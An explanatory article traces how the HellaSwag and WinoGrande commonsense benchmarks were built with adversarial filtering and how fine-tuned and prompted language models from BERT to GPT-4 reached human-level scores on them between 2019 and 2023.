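# How quickly the HellaSwag and WinoGrande commonsense benchmarks were saturated

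## How the two tests were built to be hard for BERT, 2018 to 2019

HellaSwag and WinoGrande are multiple-choice benchmarks of everyday reasoning, fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published both in 2019. They wanted questions that almost anyone could answer but the strongest models of the day could not. They were chiefly thinking of BERT, which Google had released in October 2018. Within four years, the best models had scored higher than people on WinoGrande and within half a point of them on HellaSwag.

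A HellaSwag question gives the start of a scene, or of a how-to article, and four ways it might go on. In one example from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, a man puts a little lubricant on a bench stone, picks up a knife and explains how to sharpen it. The endings, in shortened form, are:

- he uses a sharpener to smooth out the stone using the knife;
- he shows how to cut the bottom and fits a tube on the inner corner;
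- he bends down, grabs the knife and removes the appliance;
- he stops sharpening and cuts slivers off some paper to show how sharp the knife is.

The last is right. BERT gave the first a probability of 100%, although it has the knife sharpening the stone.

Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two options for who or what the blank refers to. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives a pair of examples. The first is roughly "The pizza was warmer than the hot dog because ___ was in the oven for a longer time," where the blank refers to the pizza. The second replaces "longer" with "shorter", which makes the hot dog the correct answer.

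Random guessing would get 25% of HellaSwag questions and 50% of WinoGrande questions right, which is called the chance level. The human baseline is the accuracy of a majority vote among crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). It was 95.6% on HellaSwag, with five workers per question on a sample of 400 questions, and 94.0% on WinoGrande, with three workers per question.

Between those two marks, a model's score depends a good deal on how researchers put the questions to it. Researchers first pre-trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, training it to fill in words they had hidden (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). In the next stage, fine-tuning, researchers continue the training on the benchmark's own training questions, with the answers supplied. For a four-choice question, they join the opening to each ending, have the model score the four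 combinations, and adjust all its weights so that the correct one scores highest. A prompted model isn't trained on the benchmark. It is given the question alone (zero-shot) or after a few solved examples in its input (few-shot). Almost all the scores from 2018 and 2019 come from fine-tuned models.

### SWAG, which lasted two months

HellaSwag replaced *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), an earlier test by much the same team. *SWAG* has 113,000 questions drawn from video captions, each asking what happens next. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and in the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

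Writing the wrong answers is the hard part of making such a test. People who write them by hand fall into habits of wording, and a model can learn those habits instead of the subject. Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts. On one older test of sentence understanding, a program that only looked at short runs of words reached 67%, against a baseline of 34%. The SWAG team therefore had a small language model write up to 1,023 endings for each caption, then selected among them with a method they called adversarial filtering. They trained four simple classifiers to tell real endings from machine-written ones using only stylistic features, such as length and common words, and replaced the machine-written endings that the classifiers identified with ones they misclassified. Over many rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the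 remaining endings.

The filtering seemed to work. The best model at the time scored 59.2% on SWAG, while five crowd workers voting together scored 88%. But the SWAG paper warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, because the filters checked only the style of the second sentence.

SWAG appeared in August 2018. In October, Devlin and colleagues reported a score of 86.3% for BERT-Large, the larger of BERT's two versions, which has 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI's GPT, a model from the same year that learned by predicting the next word, scored 78.0%. The human score came from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about six points either way, and BERT's score falls within it. Metz covered the result in the New York Times that November, in *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*. In the article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute,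 acknowledged that BERT had passed his lab's test but thought machines were still a long way from human common sense.

The HellaSwag paper opens with a post-mortem. Zellers and colleagues damaged SWAG's questions in various ways, retrained BERT on each damaged version and measured what it could still do:

| What BERT saw | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| The full question | 86.7% |
| The endings only, without the context | 74.8% |
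| The endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

Chance is 25%, so BERT could find the right ending to most questions from the endings' unordered words alone. It still scored higher than the previous best model had with the full question. Because the team retrained BERT each time, the experiment shows how much information had leaked into the endings, but it doesn't strictly show that BERT relied on the leak when it had the whole question. A transfer test suggests that it did, though. BERT fine-tuned on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which has the same format and some of the same source material.

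The team found that the model used to generate the wrong endings had left patterns in them that BERT could detect. When they reran the filtering on those endings with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, however many endings they swapped, because every ending in the pool had these patterns. When GPT generated the endings instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

### HellaSwag

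The remedy was to use the best available writer and the best available judge. The procedure went as follows.

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT on their source texts, which were video captions from a collection called ActivityNet and how-to articles from the website WikiHow. They then had it write a large pool of endings for each context.
2. They gave each context a handful of these wrong endings, nine for a caption and five for an article, and split the contexts at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
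3. They took a fresh copy of BERT-Large, trained it on the 80% to pick out the real ending, and ran it on the 20%.
4. Where BERT easily spotted a wrong ending in the 20%, they replaced it with one from the pool that BERT found harder to tell from the real thing.
5. They split the data again and repeated the process until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
6. Crowd workers then saw each context with six endings, one real and five by GPT. The researchers replaced any machine-written ending that workers found realistic, over several rounds, and kept the contexts on which workers agreed best.

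Each round of filtering uses a new random split of the data, so a model trained on any part of the finished test should learn no easy pattern that carries over to another part.

The human checks in the sixth step made the test somewhat easier for BERT. Before them, BERT scored 25.5% on the video captions, almost exactly chance, but people scored only 60%. People got much of the same material wrong because many of GPT's short endings were sensible. The checks raised the human score to 94%. After its final training, BERT scored 51.7% on the same source.

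The difficulty of the test depended on the length of the endings. A language model makes few mistakes in an ending of one short sentence, so people cannot reliably tell it from the real one. In a long ending, it makes enough mistakes that BERT can detect them too. On WikiHow text, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. The team chose two-sentence endings, after a context of up to three sentences. They called this length the "Goldilocks zone", where generated endings contain nonsense that people see at once but BERT misses. The WikiHow endings average 41 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 13 for the captions, and people scored 93.5% on them even before any checking.

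The finished test had 70,000 questions, 25,000 from captions and 45,000 from WikiHow. Half of the validation and test questions came from kinds of activity that the training questions left out. These are the published results on the test set:

| | Overall | Familiar activities | New activities | Captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| ESIM+ELMo (best on SWAG before GPT and BERT) | 33.3% | 34.2% | 32.3% | 36.6% | 31.5% |
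| BERT-Base | 40.5% | 42.8% | 38.3% | 45.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT | 41.7% | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| BERT-Large | 47.3% | 49.7% | 45.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Human baseline | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

BERT-Large still scored highest of any model on HellaSwag, even though the test's wrong endings were chosen to fool it. The questions were hard for every model the researchers could obtain, which they took as a sign that the problem went deeper than one model's quirks.

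Zellers and colleagues tested whether questions filtered against one model would stay hard for a stronger one. They built variants of the WikiHow questions with weaker filters and no human checks, then tested BERT-Large on them. It scored 63% on questions filtered with BERT-Base, a model about a third of its size. They found this reassuring because the stronger model gained, but not enough to solve the task. They extrapolated that human-level accuracy would take an enormous amount of computing unless methods improved. The result can also be read more pessimistically, since a threefold increase in size had already removed a good part of the difficulty the filter added, and models were about to grow by much more than that.

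### WinoGrande

WinoGrande was modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. The challenge had 273 problems, written by experts in near-identical pairs where changing one word changes the answer. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too large", and "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The three tried to rule out problems that word association could solve, but later researchers found such associations in 13.5% of the problems, and by 2019 models were scoring around 90% on a version of the challenge.

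Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted far more problems of the same kind, so they had crowd workers write them. To avoid repetitive sentences, they gave each worker a random WikiHow article and asked for a pair of sentences built around a word from it. The two sentences had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers then checked each question, and the team discarded any that were ambiguous or could be answered from the few words around the blank.

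That removes individual bad questions but doesn't catch patterns that show only across thousands of them. In one question that the team's filter later flagged, a rock kept its balance while a log tumbled down, because "it" was better situated for stability. The sentence describes the rock positively and the log negatively, and the clause with the pronoun is also positive. A model can therefore answer correctly by matching positive with positive, without any knowledge of rocks.

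For this the team devised AFLite, a lighter form of adversarial filtering. Where HellaSwag's filter swaps wrong answers, AFLite deletes whole questions. In the version of the paper from November 2019, which describes the benchmark that people have used since, it works like this. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT with more training data and longer training, on 6,000 of their 53,000 valid questions, and then set those 6,000 aside. They had RoBERTa turn each of the remaining 47,000 or so into an embedding, a long list of numbers that stands for its content. Then came the filtering rounds:

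- In each round they trained 64 linear classifiers, about the simplest kind there is, each on a different random set of 10,000 embeddings, and had every classifier predict the answers to the questions it had not seen.
- A question's score was the share of those predictions that were correct.
- They deleted up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided the score was at least 75%.
- They stopped when fewer than 500 questions qualified, or when fewer than 10,000 were left.

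At 500 questions a round, that comes to more than sixty rounds, which left 12,282 questions. The team used 1,767 for testing, 1,267 for validation and 9,248 for training. It also released about 31,000 of the deleted questions as extra training material, for a total of 40,398 training questions. Filtering reduced the KL divergence, one statistical measure of how far apart the two answer groups lie, from 2.53 to 0.12, where zero means they overlap completely. Deleting questions at random hardly changed it.

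On the test set BERT scored 64.9%, RoBERTa 79.1% and people 94.0%. These figures differ from those in the first version of the paper, which appeared in July 2019 and used BERT as the filter:

| | July 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 56,000 | 77,000 |
| Model behind the embeddings | BERT | RoBERTa |
| Training items per classifier | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Questions left after filtering | 25,680 | 12,282 |
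| Best model | 61.6% (BERT) | 79.1% (RoBERTa) |
| Human baseline | 90.8% | 94.0% |

The best score rose by more than 17 points although the second filter was much stricter. Most of the gain came from RoBERTa, but the change in training questions probably contributed too. In July the models trained only on filtered questions. BERT with ordinary fine-tuning got 52.3%, barely above chance, and reached 61.6% only after preliminary training on an older set of similar problems. In November the models could also train on the questions that AFLite had deleted. When the team trained BERT and RoBERTa on the 9,248 filtered questions alone, both scored at chance, yet RoBERTa reached 59% with only about 800 questions drawn from the full training set. The models evidently learned something from the deleted questions that they did not learn from the filtered ones. It could be common sense that is easier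 to pick up from simpler examples, or a remnant of the patterns that AFLite was meant to remove, in which case some of those patterns survived in the test set.

### How hard the tests were at the start

BERT's 47.3% on HellaSwag and 64.9% on WinoGrande are not directly comparable, because a guesser gets 25% on one and 50% on the other. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from chance to the human baseline a model has covered:

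share of the range = (score − chance) ÷ (human baseline − chance)

On HellaSwag, BERT covered (47.3 − 25) ÷ (95.6 − 25), or about 32%, of the range between chance and human accuracy. On WinoGrande it covered (64.9 − 50) ÷ (94.0 − 50), or about 34%. Both tests were designed to be hard for BERT, and by this measure they were about equally hard. Both were far harder than SWAG, where BERT had covered 97% of the range.

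The paper that introduced the final version of WinoGrande reported that RoBERTa scored 79.1%, which is 66% of the way from chance to the human score. RoBERTa did this well even though it was the strongest model WinoGrande's creators had and they had used it to filter the test. HellaSwag was difficult for a few weeks before RoBERTa existed, but by July 2019 RoBERTa had scored 85.2% on the leaderboard kept by Zellers and colleagues.

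Neither team expected its questions to stay hard for good. The HellaSwag paper recommends that, once its dataset is solved, researchers collect another in the same format, with the newest models as writer and judge, and see where models fail. It argues that the task itself, as opposed to a particular set of questions, is solved only when nobody can build a harder version. It ties this to progress in machine writing, because the method needs a writing model that still makes mistakes people can see. Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted researchers to stop building one static benchmark and working on it for a decade or two, and asked for benchmarks that change along with the models.

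## Models trained on the tests' own examples, 2019 to 2022

RoBERTa entered the HellaSwag leaderboard with a score of 85.2% on July 25, 2019, 67 days after the test's first results. This closed 37.9 points of the 48.3-point gap between BERT-Large and people. RoBERTa was fine-tuned, as were the models that overtook it over the next three years.

### RoBERTa and the HellaSwag plateau

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and is almost the same size (355 million parameters to BERT-Large's 340 million). They differ mainly in pre-training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's training, measured how much the main choices mattered, and concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They trained their own version for longer and in larger batches. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) lists the other changes. The team used 160 gigabytes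 of text, more than ten times as much as BERT had. They hid different words each time a sentence came up, whereas BERT's makers chose the hidden words once, in advance. They also dropped BERT's second training exercise, judging whether one sentence followed another in the original text. RoBERTa scored far higher than BERT on HellaSwag without this exercise, even though it seems like relevant practice for the benchmark.

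Larger models also scored higher. On the same day, two versions of Grover, a University of Washington model for writing and detecting fake news, appeared on Zellers and colleagues' leaderboard. Grover-Large scored 57.2%, and Grover-Mega, which has about four times as many parameters (1.5 billion), scored 75.4%. But RoBERTa beat Grover-Mega by almost ten points at less than a quarter of its size, so better pre-training could make up for having far fewer parameters. The comparison is imperfect, because Grover learned only from news articles and reads text in one direction, while RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of a gap.

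RoBERTa improved on BERT-Large much more on the WikiHow questions than on the video captions. On WikiHow the score rose from 45.0% to 90.9%, within six points of people. On the captions it rose from 51.7% to 74.6%, almost 20 points below people. This may be partly because the WikiHow endings are longer, which gives a stronger model more chances to find a mistake. RoBERTa's training text from the web may also have included some of the WikiHow articles. The model scored 4.2 points higher on activities that appeared in the training questions than on new ones, while people showed no such difference, so some of its score probably came from training on similar questions.

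For the next eight months the best score on this leaderboard barely moved. New entries in January and February 2020 scored 82.2% and 83.7%, below RoBERTa. In March a Microsoft model called ALUM reached 85.6%. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, had taken the finished RoBERTa and trained it further on 82 gigabytes of text. At each step they searched for a small change to the input's numerical representation that would alter the model's prediction as much as possible, then adjusted the model to make the change matter less. The quantity they minimized, averaged over the training data, was:

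loss(f(x), y) + α × max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here x is the input, f(x) the model's prediction, y the right answer and δ a small change to the input. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalizes the model when that small change alters its prediction, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The extra pre-training took a week on two large machines, and the resulting model scored only 0.4 points higher than RoBERTa, with a gain of 2.5 points on the captions and a loss of 0.8 on WikiHow.

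### UNICORN and the approach to human accuracy

The next large gain came with a much larger model. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) started from the largest version (11 billion parameters) of T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. They trained it on six commonsense benchmarks together, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and then on HellaSwag alone. The resulting model, UNICORN, scored 93.9% on HellaSwag.

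UNICORN's score comes from the test set, through a leaderboard at the Allen Institute to which its team submitted the model. UNICORN is missing from the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues keep. The two leaderboards also give different scores for RoBERTa, presumably because different teams fine-tuned it differently. The Allen Institute lists a single RoBERTa at 81.7% and a group of RoBERTa models at 85.5%, while Zellers and colleagues list RoBERTa at 85.2%.

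The human baseline is uncertain by about two points either way because it is based on only 400 questions, and UNICORN's score falls just inside that margin. By March 2021, HellaSwag could no longer clearly separate the best model from people.

Most of UNICORN's gain probably came from its size. When Lourie and colleagues ran the experiment on a T5 with 770 million parameters, the model scored 82.8% on the validation set after training on HellaSwag alone, and 83.0% after training on the other five benchmarks first. Larger models may benefit more from this earlier training, as the team found on another benchmark, but the benefit would have to be much larger to explain an eleven-point gain.

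By October 2022 a model no longer had to be that large. In *Task Compass*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a 567-million-parameter model, based on Microsoft's BERT descendant DeBERTa, on 40 datasets. It scored 95.6% on HellaSwag's validation set, and 96.1% when they used only 14 related datasets. They reported matching human performance on the HellaSwag leaderboard. DeBERTa trained on 40 datasets in the style of an earlier method scored only 83.6% on HellaSwag, although it came within four points of their model on five other commonsense benchmarks.

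An earlier DeBERTa model may have come close to human accuracy before that. OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag*, which collects published scores, lists a DeBERTa score of 93% under June 2020 and links it to *DeBERTa* (2020). But that paper's main results are on other benchmarks. The date is also doubtful, because the paper's abstract mentions a ranking from January 2021 and so was revised after June 2020. In 2021, Lourie and colleagues still gave 85.5% as the best earlier score on the Allen Institute's leaderboard.

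### WinoGrande's learning-curve score

WinoGrande's leaderboard ranked models by how well they did across different amounts of training data. Sakaguchi and colleagues released training sets in five sizes, which TensorFlow's dataset catalog lists as 160, 640, 2,558, 10,234 and 40,398 questions. A team fine-tuned a separate copy of its model on each set and submitted the answers from all five copies.

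The ranking used the area under the curve (AUC). To get it, one plots accuracy against the number of training questions, giving each fourfold increase the same width, and takes the average height of the line. If the five accuracies are a₁ to a₅, this is approximately:

AUC = (a₁/2 + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅/2) ÷ 4

The metric favors models that answer well after little training. In March 2020 Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, beat the previous best AUC by more than five points with T5-3B, the 3-billion-parameter version of T5. They turned each question into two claims. In one example, someone always goes to a friend's house because "the ___ is smaller", and the claims are "home is smaller" and "house is smaller". They had T5 judge whether the rest of the sentence supported each claim, and chose the one with the higher probability. These are the test results for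 T5-3B and RoBERTa:

| Training questions | RoBERTa | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% | 68.3% |
| 640 | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% | 77.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% | 82.4% |
| 40,398 | 79.1% | 84.6% |
| AUC | 66.4 | 76.7 |

With 160 training questions, T5-3B did slightly better than RoBERTa with 2,558.

UNICORN has two correct WinoGrande scores, an AUC of 86.6 and an accuracy of 91.3% with all the training questions. They are easy to confuse because Lourie and colleagues print the AUC with a percent sign, in a list of accuracies. Wizwand's *Commonsense Reasoning on Winogrande v1.1 (test)* gives the accuracy as 91.28%, which explains why some papers have 91.2%. The team left WinoGrande out of the first round of training for these tests, because otherwise the copy meant to learn from 160 questions would already have been trained on thousands.

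It is less clear what the models had learned. Lin and colleagues wrote that their result could mean that WinoGrande still contained patterns a more sophisticated model could exploit, or that models were making some real progress in common sense. Researchers had long assumed that people rarely write down facts such as that a tuba is too big for a backpack, but Lin and colleagues suggested that a large enough body of text might contain them.

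The score after 160 questions is some evidence for real knowledge, since so few questions can't teach a model many of the test's own patterns. But as Lourie and colleagues point out, Google had mixed another set of benchmarks, SuperGLUE, into T5's pre-training. SuperGLUE includes Winograd problems, so T5 had practice that RoBERTa lacked. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) describes UNICORN's score as coming "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning" and argues that many WinoGrande sentences don't meet the original rules for a Winograd problem.

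### Passing people on WinoGrande

UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on question-answering datasets in several formats, scored between T5-3B and UNICORN. Lourie and colleagues list its AUC as 85.7, and OpenCodePapers' *common sense reasoning on winogrande* gives its accuracy as 89.4% in an entry dated May 2020. UNICORN led it by only 0.9 points of AUC and about two points of accuracy.

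In February 2022 Google's ST-MoE-32B scored 96.1%, higher than people (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022, *ST-MoE*). The model has 269 billion parameters, but it is sparse, meaning that a router sends each piece of text to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Running it therefore takes about as much computing as running an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

ST-MoE-32B's 96.1% comes from the validation set, where people scored 94.1%. Many researchers report validation scores for WinoGrande because the test answers aren't public, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains. The two-point lead is about 25 of the 1,267 questions. Validation scores can run slightly high because teams often use the same questions to choose between versions of a model. However, RoBERTa's validation score was only 0.2 points above its test score, and T5-3B's was 0.8 points above. Lowering ST-MoE-32B's score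 by either amount would still leave it ahead of people.

### The estimate of 118,000 training questions

When Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, they estimated that the best models of the day would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people, almost three times the 40,398 they had released. ST-MoE-32B later passed the human score using the released training questions.

For RoBERTa, the estimate may even have been too low. Its last fourfold increase in training questions added 4.4 points and left it 14.9 points behind people. At that rate it would have needed about 3.4 more fourfold increases to match them, or over four million questions. The same calculation for T5-3B gives about 15 million, because its last increase added only 2.2 points. T5-3B looked further from human accuracy by this method, even though it was a much better model, because it had started with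 a higher score and had less to gain from each additional question.

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers fine-tuned new models on the same training questions. Zoph and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, with three models fine-tuned on the full WinoGrande training set. An ordinary model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 75.4% on the validation set, and a sparse model that used about the same amount of computation per question scored 81.7%. ST-MoE-32B, which used about 30 times as much computation per question and was pre-trained on almost three times as much text, scored 96.1%. RoBERTa's learning curve could not have predicted this result, because it showed only the effect of adding training questions while the model's size and pre-training stayed fixed.

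Zellers and colleagues had made a similar forecast for HellaSwag, measured in computing time instead of training questions and assuming that methods did not improve. RoBERTa, which had better pre-training, came out two months later.

These are the main results of fine-tuned models on the two tests, with the share of the range from chance to the human baseline that each had covered:

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Accuracy | Questions | Share of the range |
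|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | Test | 32% |
| HellaSwag | July 2019 | Grover-Large | 57.2% | Test | 46% |
| HellaSwag | July 2019 | Grover-Mega | 75.4% | Test | 71% |
| HellaSwag | July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | Test | 85% |
| HellaSwag | March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6% | Test | 86% |
| HellaSwag | March 2021 | UNICORN | 93.9% | Test | 98% |
| HellaSwag | October 2022 | Zhang and colleagues' model | 96.1% | Validation | 101% |
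| WinoGrande | November 2019 | BERT | 64.9% | Test | 34% |
| WinoGrande | November 2019 | RoBERTa | 79.1% | Test | 66% |
| WinoGrande | March 2020 | T5-3B | 84.6% | Test | 79% |
| WinoGrande | May 2020 | UnifiedQA | 89.4% | Not stated | 90% |
| WinoGrande | March 2021 | UNICORN | 91.3% | Test | 94% |
| WinoGrande | February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | 96.1% | Validation | 105% |
| WinoGrande | October 2022 | Zhang and colleagues' model | 90.5% | Validation | 92% |

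## Prompted models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and after, 2020 to 2024

In May 2020, OpenAI published results on both benchmarks for GPT-3, which it had not trained on either. With a few solved questions in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag and 77.7% on WinoGrande. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, level with people, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, 6.5 points behind them.

### How a prompted model answers

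Given some text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used these probabilities to get answers to multiple-choice questions. One of their HellaSwag examples describes a woman and a girl making cake pops in a kitchen. In the right ending, they bake the cake pops, then frost and decorate them. In one of the wrong endings, they taste the cake pops while putting them on plates. The team attached each ending to the description and looked up the probability GPT-3 assigned to each token, given everything before it.

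Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole ending, but this favors short endings. If a model gave every token a probability of one half, a five-token ending would come out at 1 in 32 and a ten-token ending at 1 in 1,024, even though neither reads less naturally than the other. The team therefore added up the logarithms of the probabilities and divided by the number of tokens. For an ending with tokens t₁ to tₙ:

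score = [log P(t₁ | context) + … + log P(tₙ | context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)] ÷ n

The ending with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

Other researchers correct for length differently, so the same model can have several HellaSwag scores. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes the main options, which are to leave an ending's log-probability uncorrected, divide it by the ending's length in bytes, or subtract the ending's log-probability without its context. Dividing by bytes keeps scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. EleutherAI's own testing software, which many developers use, reports both an uncorrected score and one corrected by bytes. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (2026) found that dividing by length often overcorrects and makes models favor longer answers.

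WinoGrande avoids this problem. The researchers put each option in the blank and compare how probable the rest of the sentence is. For the pizza and the hot dog, they would compare the probability of "was in the oven for a longer time" after "because the pizza" and after "because the hot dog". The scored words are the same both times, so length makes no difference.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was given all the options, labelled with letters, and had to choose a letter. It could therefore compare the endings with each other, while GPT-3 had scored each one separately. The format can affect scores substantially. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% when testers compared the probabilities of the answers and 78.6% when it chose a letter, with 25 examples both times. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored about 53% either way.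 Some of the difference between GPT-3's and GPT-4's scores may come from the format, although a model has to be fairly capable to benefit from it.

### Why this is harder than fine-tuning

A prompted model gets only a handful of solved questions, while a fine-tuned one could train on up to 40,398 from WinoGrande. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, credit GPT-3 with first showing that so few examples could produce impressive results.

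Small models benefit greatly from training on a benchmark's own questions. In October 2022, a version of T5 with 770 million parameters entered Zellers and colleagues' HellaSwag leaderboard with a score of 34.3%. It had been trained on other question-answering datasets, apparently not including HellaSwag. A T5 of the same size that Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned on HellaSwag scored 82.8% on the validation set. GPT-3's size made up for much of the lack of such training. However, by Brown and colleagues' figures, its pre-training took about 74 times as much computation as RoBERTa's, and it still scored lower than the fine-tuned RoBERTa on both benchmarks.

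A good score from a prompted model is better evidence of general ability than the same score from a fine-tuned one. Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, wrote that a fine-tuned model reaching human accuracy on one of these benchmarks would not be very impressive, because it might have learned annotation artifacts. A single model that did so on almost all of them, with at most 100 examples of each, would be much more impressive, Finnveden wrote, partly because so few examples reveal few artifacts. However, a prompted model can still use patterns that the test shares with ordinary text. It may also do badly because the test looks unlike ordinary text, even if it has the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

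### The scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

These are the main results, again with the share of the range from chance to the human baseline:

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Examples shown | Accuracy | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | May 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | 78.9% | 76% |
| HellaSwag | May 2020 | GPT-3 | A few | 79.3% | 77% |
| HellaSwag | March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 85.5% | 86% |
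| HellaSwag | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 10 | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| WinoGrande | May 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | 70.2% | 46% |
| WinoGrande | May 2020 | GPT-3 | A few | 77.7% | 63% |
| WinoGrande | January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 0 | 73.0% | 52% |
| WinoGrande | April 2022 | PaLM | 5 | 85.1% | 80% |
| WinoGrande | March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 81.6% | 72% |
| WinoGrande | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5 | 87.5% | 85% |

GPT-3's scores come from the validation sets. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised its WinoGrande score by 7.5 points but its HellaSwag score by only 0.4, and a single example lowered the HellaSwag score slightly, to 78.1%. Finnveden suggested that GPT-3 did well at choosing HellaSwag endings because it had trained on almost the same task. If so, it had little left to learn about the task from the examples.

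For a while, larger models brought only modest gains. Gopher, from Google's DeepMind, scored 79.2% on HellaSwag without examples, 0.3 points more than GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, beat it on WinoGrande by 2.8 points without examples and by less with a few. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did much better on WinoGrande. In 2023, the best HellaSwag score OpenAI could find for another developer's prompted model was 84.2%, by Meta's LLaMA.

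GPT-4 made about two thirds fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on HellaSwag and about a third fewer on WinoGrande. It also beat the best fine-tuned model on HellaSwag but not on WinoGrande, although OpenAI wrote that it had done so on both. For WinoGrande, OpenAI took PaLM's 85.1% as the highest score by any model, but UNICORN had reached 91.3% in 2021 and ST-MoE-32B 96.1% in 2022. For HellaSwag, it compared GPT-4 with ALUM's 85.6% and overlooked UNICORN's 93.9%, which made GPT-4's lead over the best fine-tuned model look much larger than it was.

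### GPT-4 against people

GPT-4's HellaSwag score comes from the withheld test set, where Zellers and colleagues list it separately for each kind of question:

| | Overall | Familiar activities | New activities | Captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 94.8% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| Human baseline | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

GPT-4 and people have almost the same overall score because GPT-4 did better on WikiHow and worse on the video captions. The human scores are based on 200 questions from each source, so they are uncertain by about 3.3 points on the captions and 2.5 on WikiHow. GPT-4's lower score on the captions therefore probably reflects a real difference, but its lead on WikiHow could be chance.

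Unlike RoBERTa, GPT-4 did no better on activities that appear in the training questions than on new ones, as one would expect of a model that had not learned from the training set.

GPT-4 matched human accuracy on HellaSwag but not on WinoGrande. One likely reason is that a 2018 model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and newer models are better at detecting the mistakes in them. WinoGrande has no machine-written text that could reveal the answer. Another possible reason is that some WinoGrande questions are unclear. A fine-tuned model can learn how the crowd workers usually meant such questions from thousands of training questions, which is not possible from five examples in a prompt.

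No later entry on the HellaSwag leaderboard came close to GPT-4. The only one, in April 2024, scored 26.8%, little better than guessing.

### The billion-hour forecast

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues forecast how much pre-training a model would need to match human accuracy on HellaSwag. They plotted the accuracy of known models against pre-training time, converted to hours on an RTX 2080 Ti (a fast graphics card at the time), and extended the trend. Assuming no improvement in algorithms or computing, the trend reached human accuracy at about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years on one card.

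The card's peak speed is about 13.4 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the forecast amounts to roughly:

10⁹ hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.34 × 10¹³ operations per second ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-4's training took. The research group Epoch estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, within a factor of 2.5 of the forecast, so the forecast appears to have been very good.

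The match is weaker than it looks. Cards rarely run at their peak speed, and the team converted the running times with a method based mainly on how fast a card can move data in and out of memory. At a third of the peak speed, a billion hours would come to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The card is also several times faster in 16-bit arithmetic, which would raise the figure. The forecast covered fine-tuned models built with 2019 methods, while GPT-4 was a prompted model that drew on four more years of improvements.

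Fine-tuned models are the proper test, and they needed far less. The first four computation figures below come from Brown and colleagues:

| Model | Tested by | Pre-training operations | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Fine-tuning | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 47.3% |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuning | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 85.2% |
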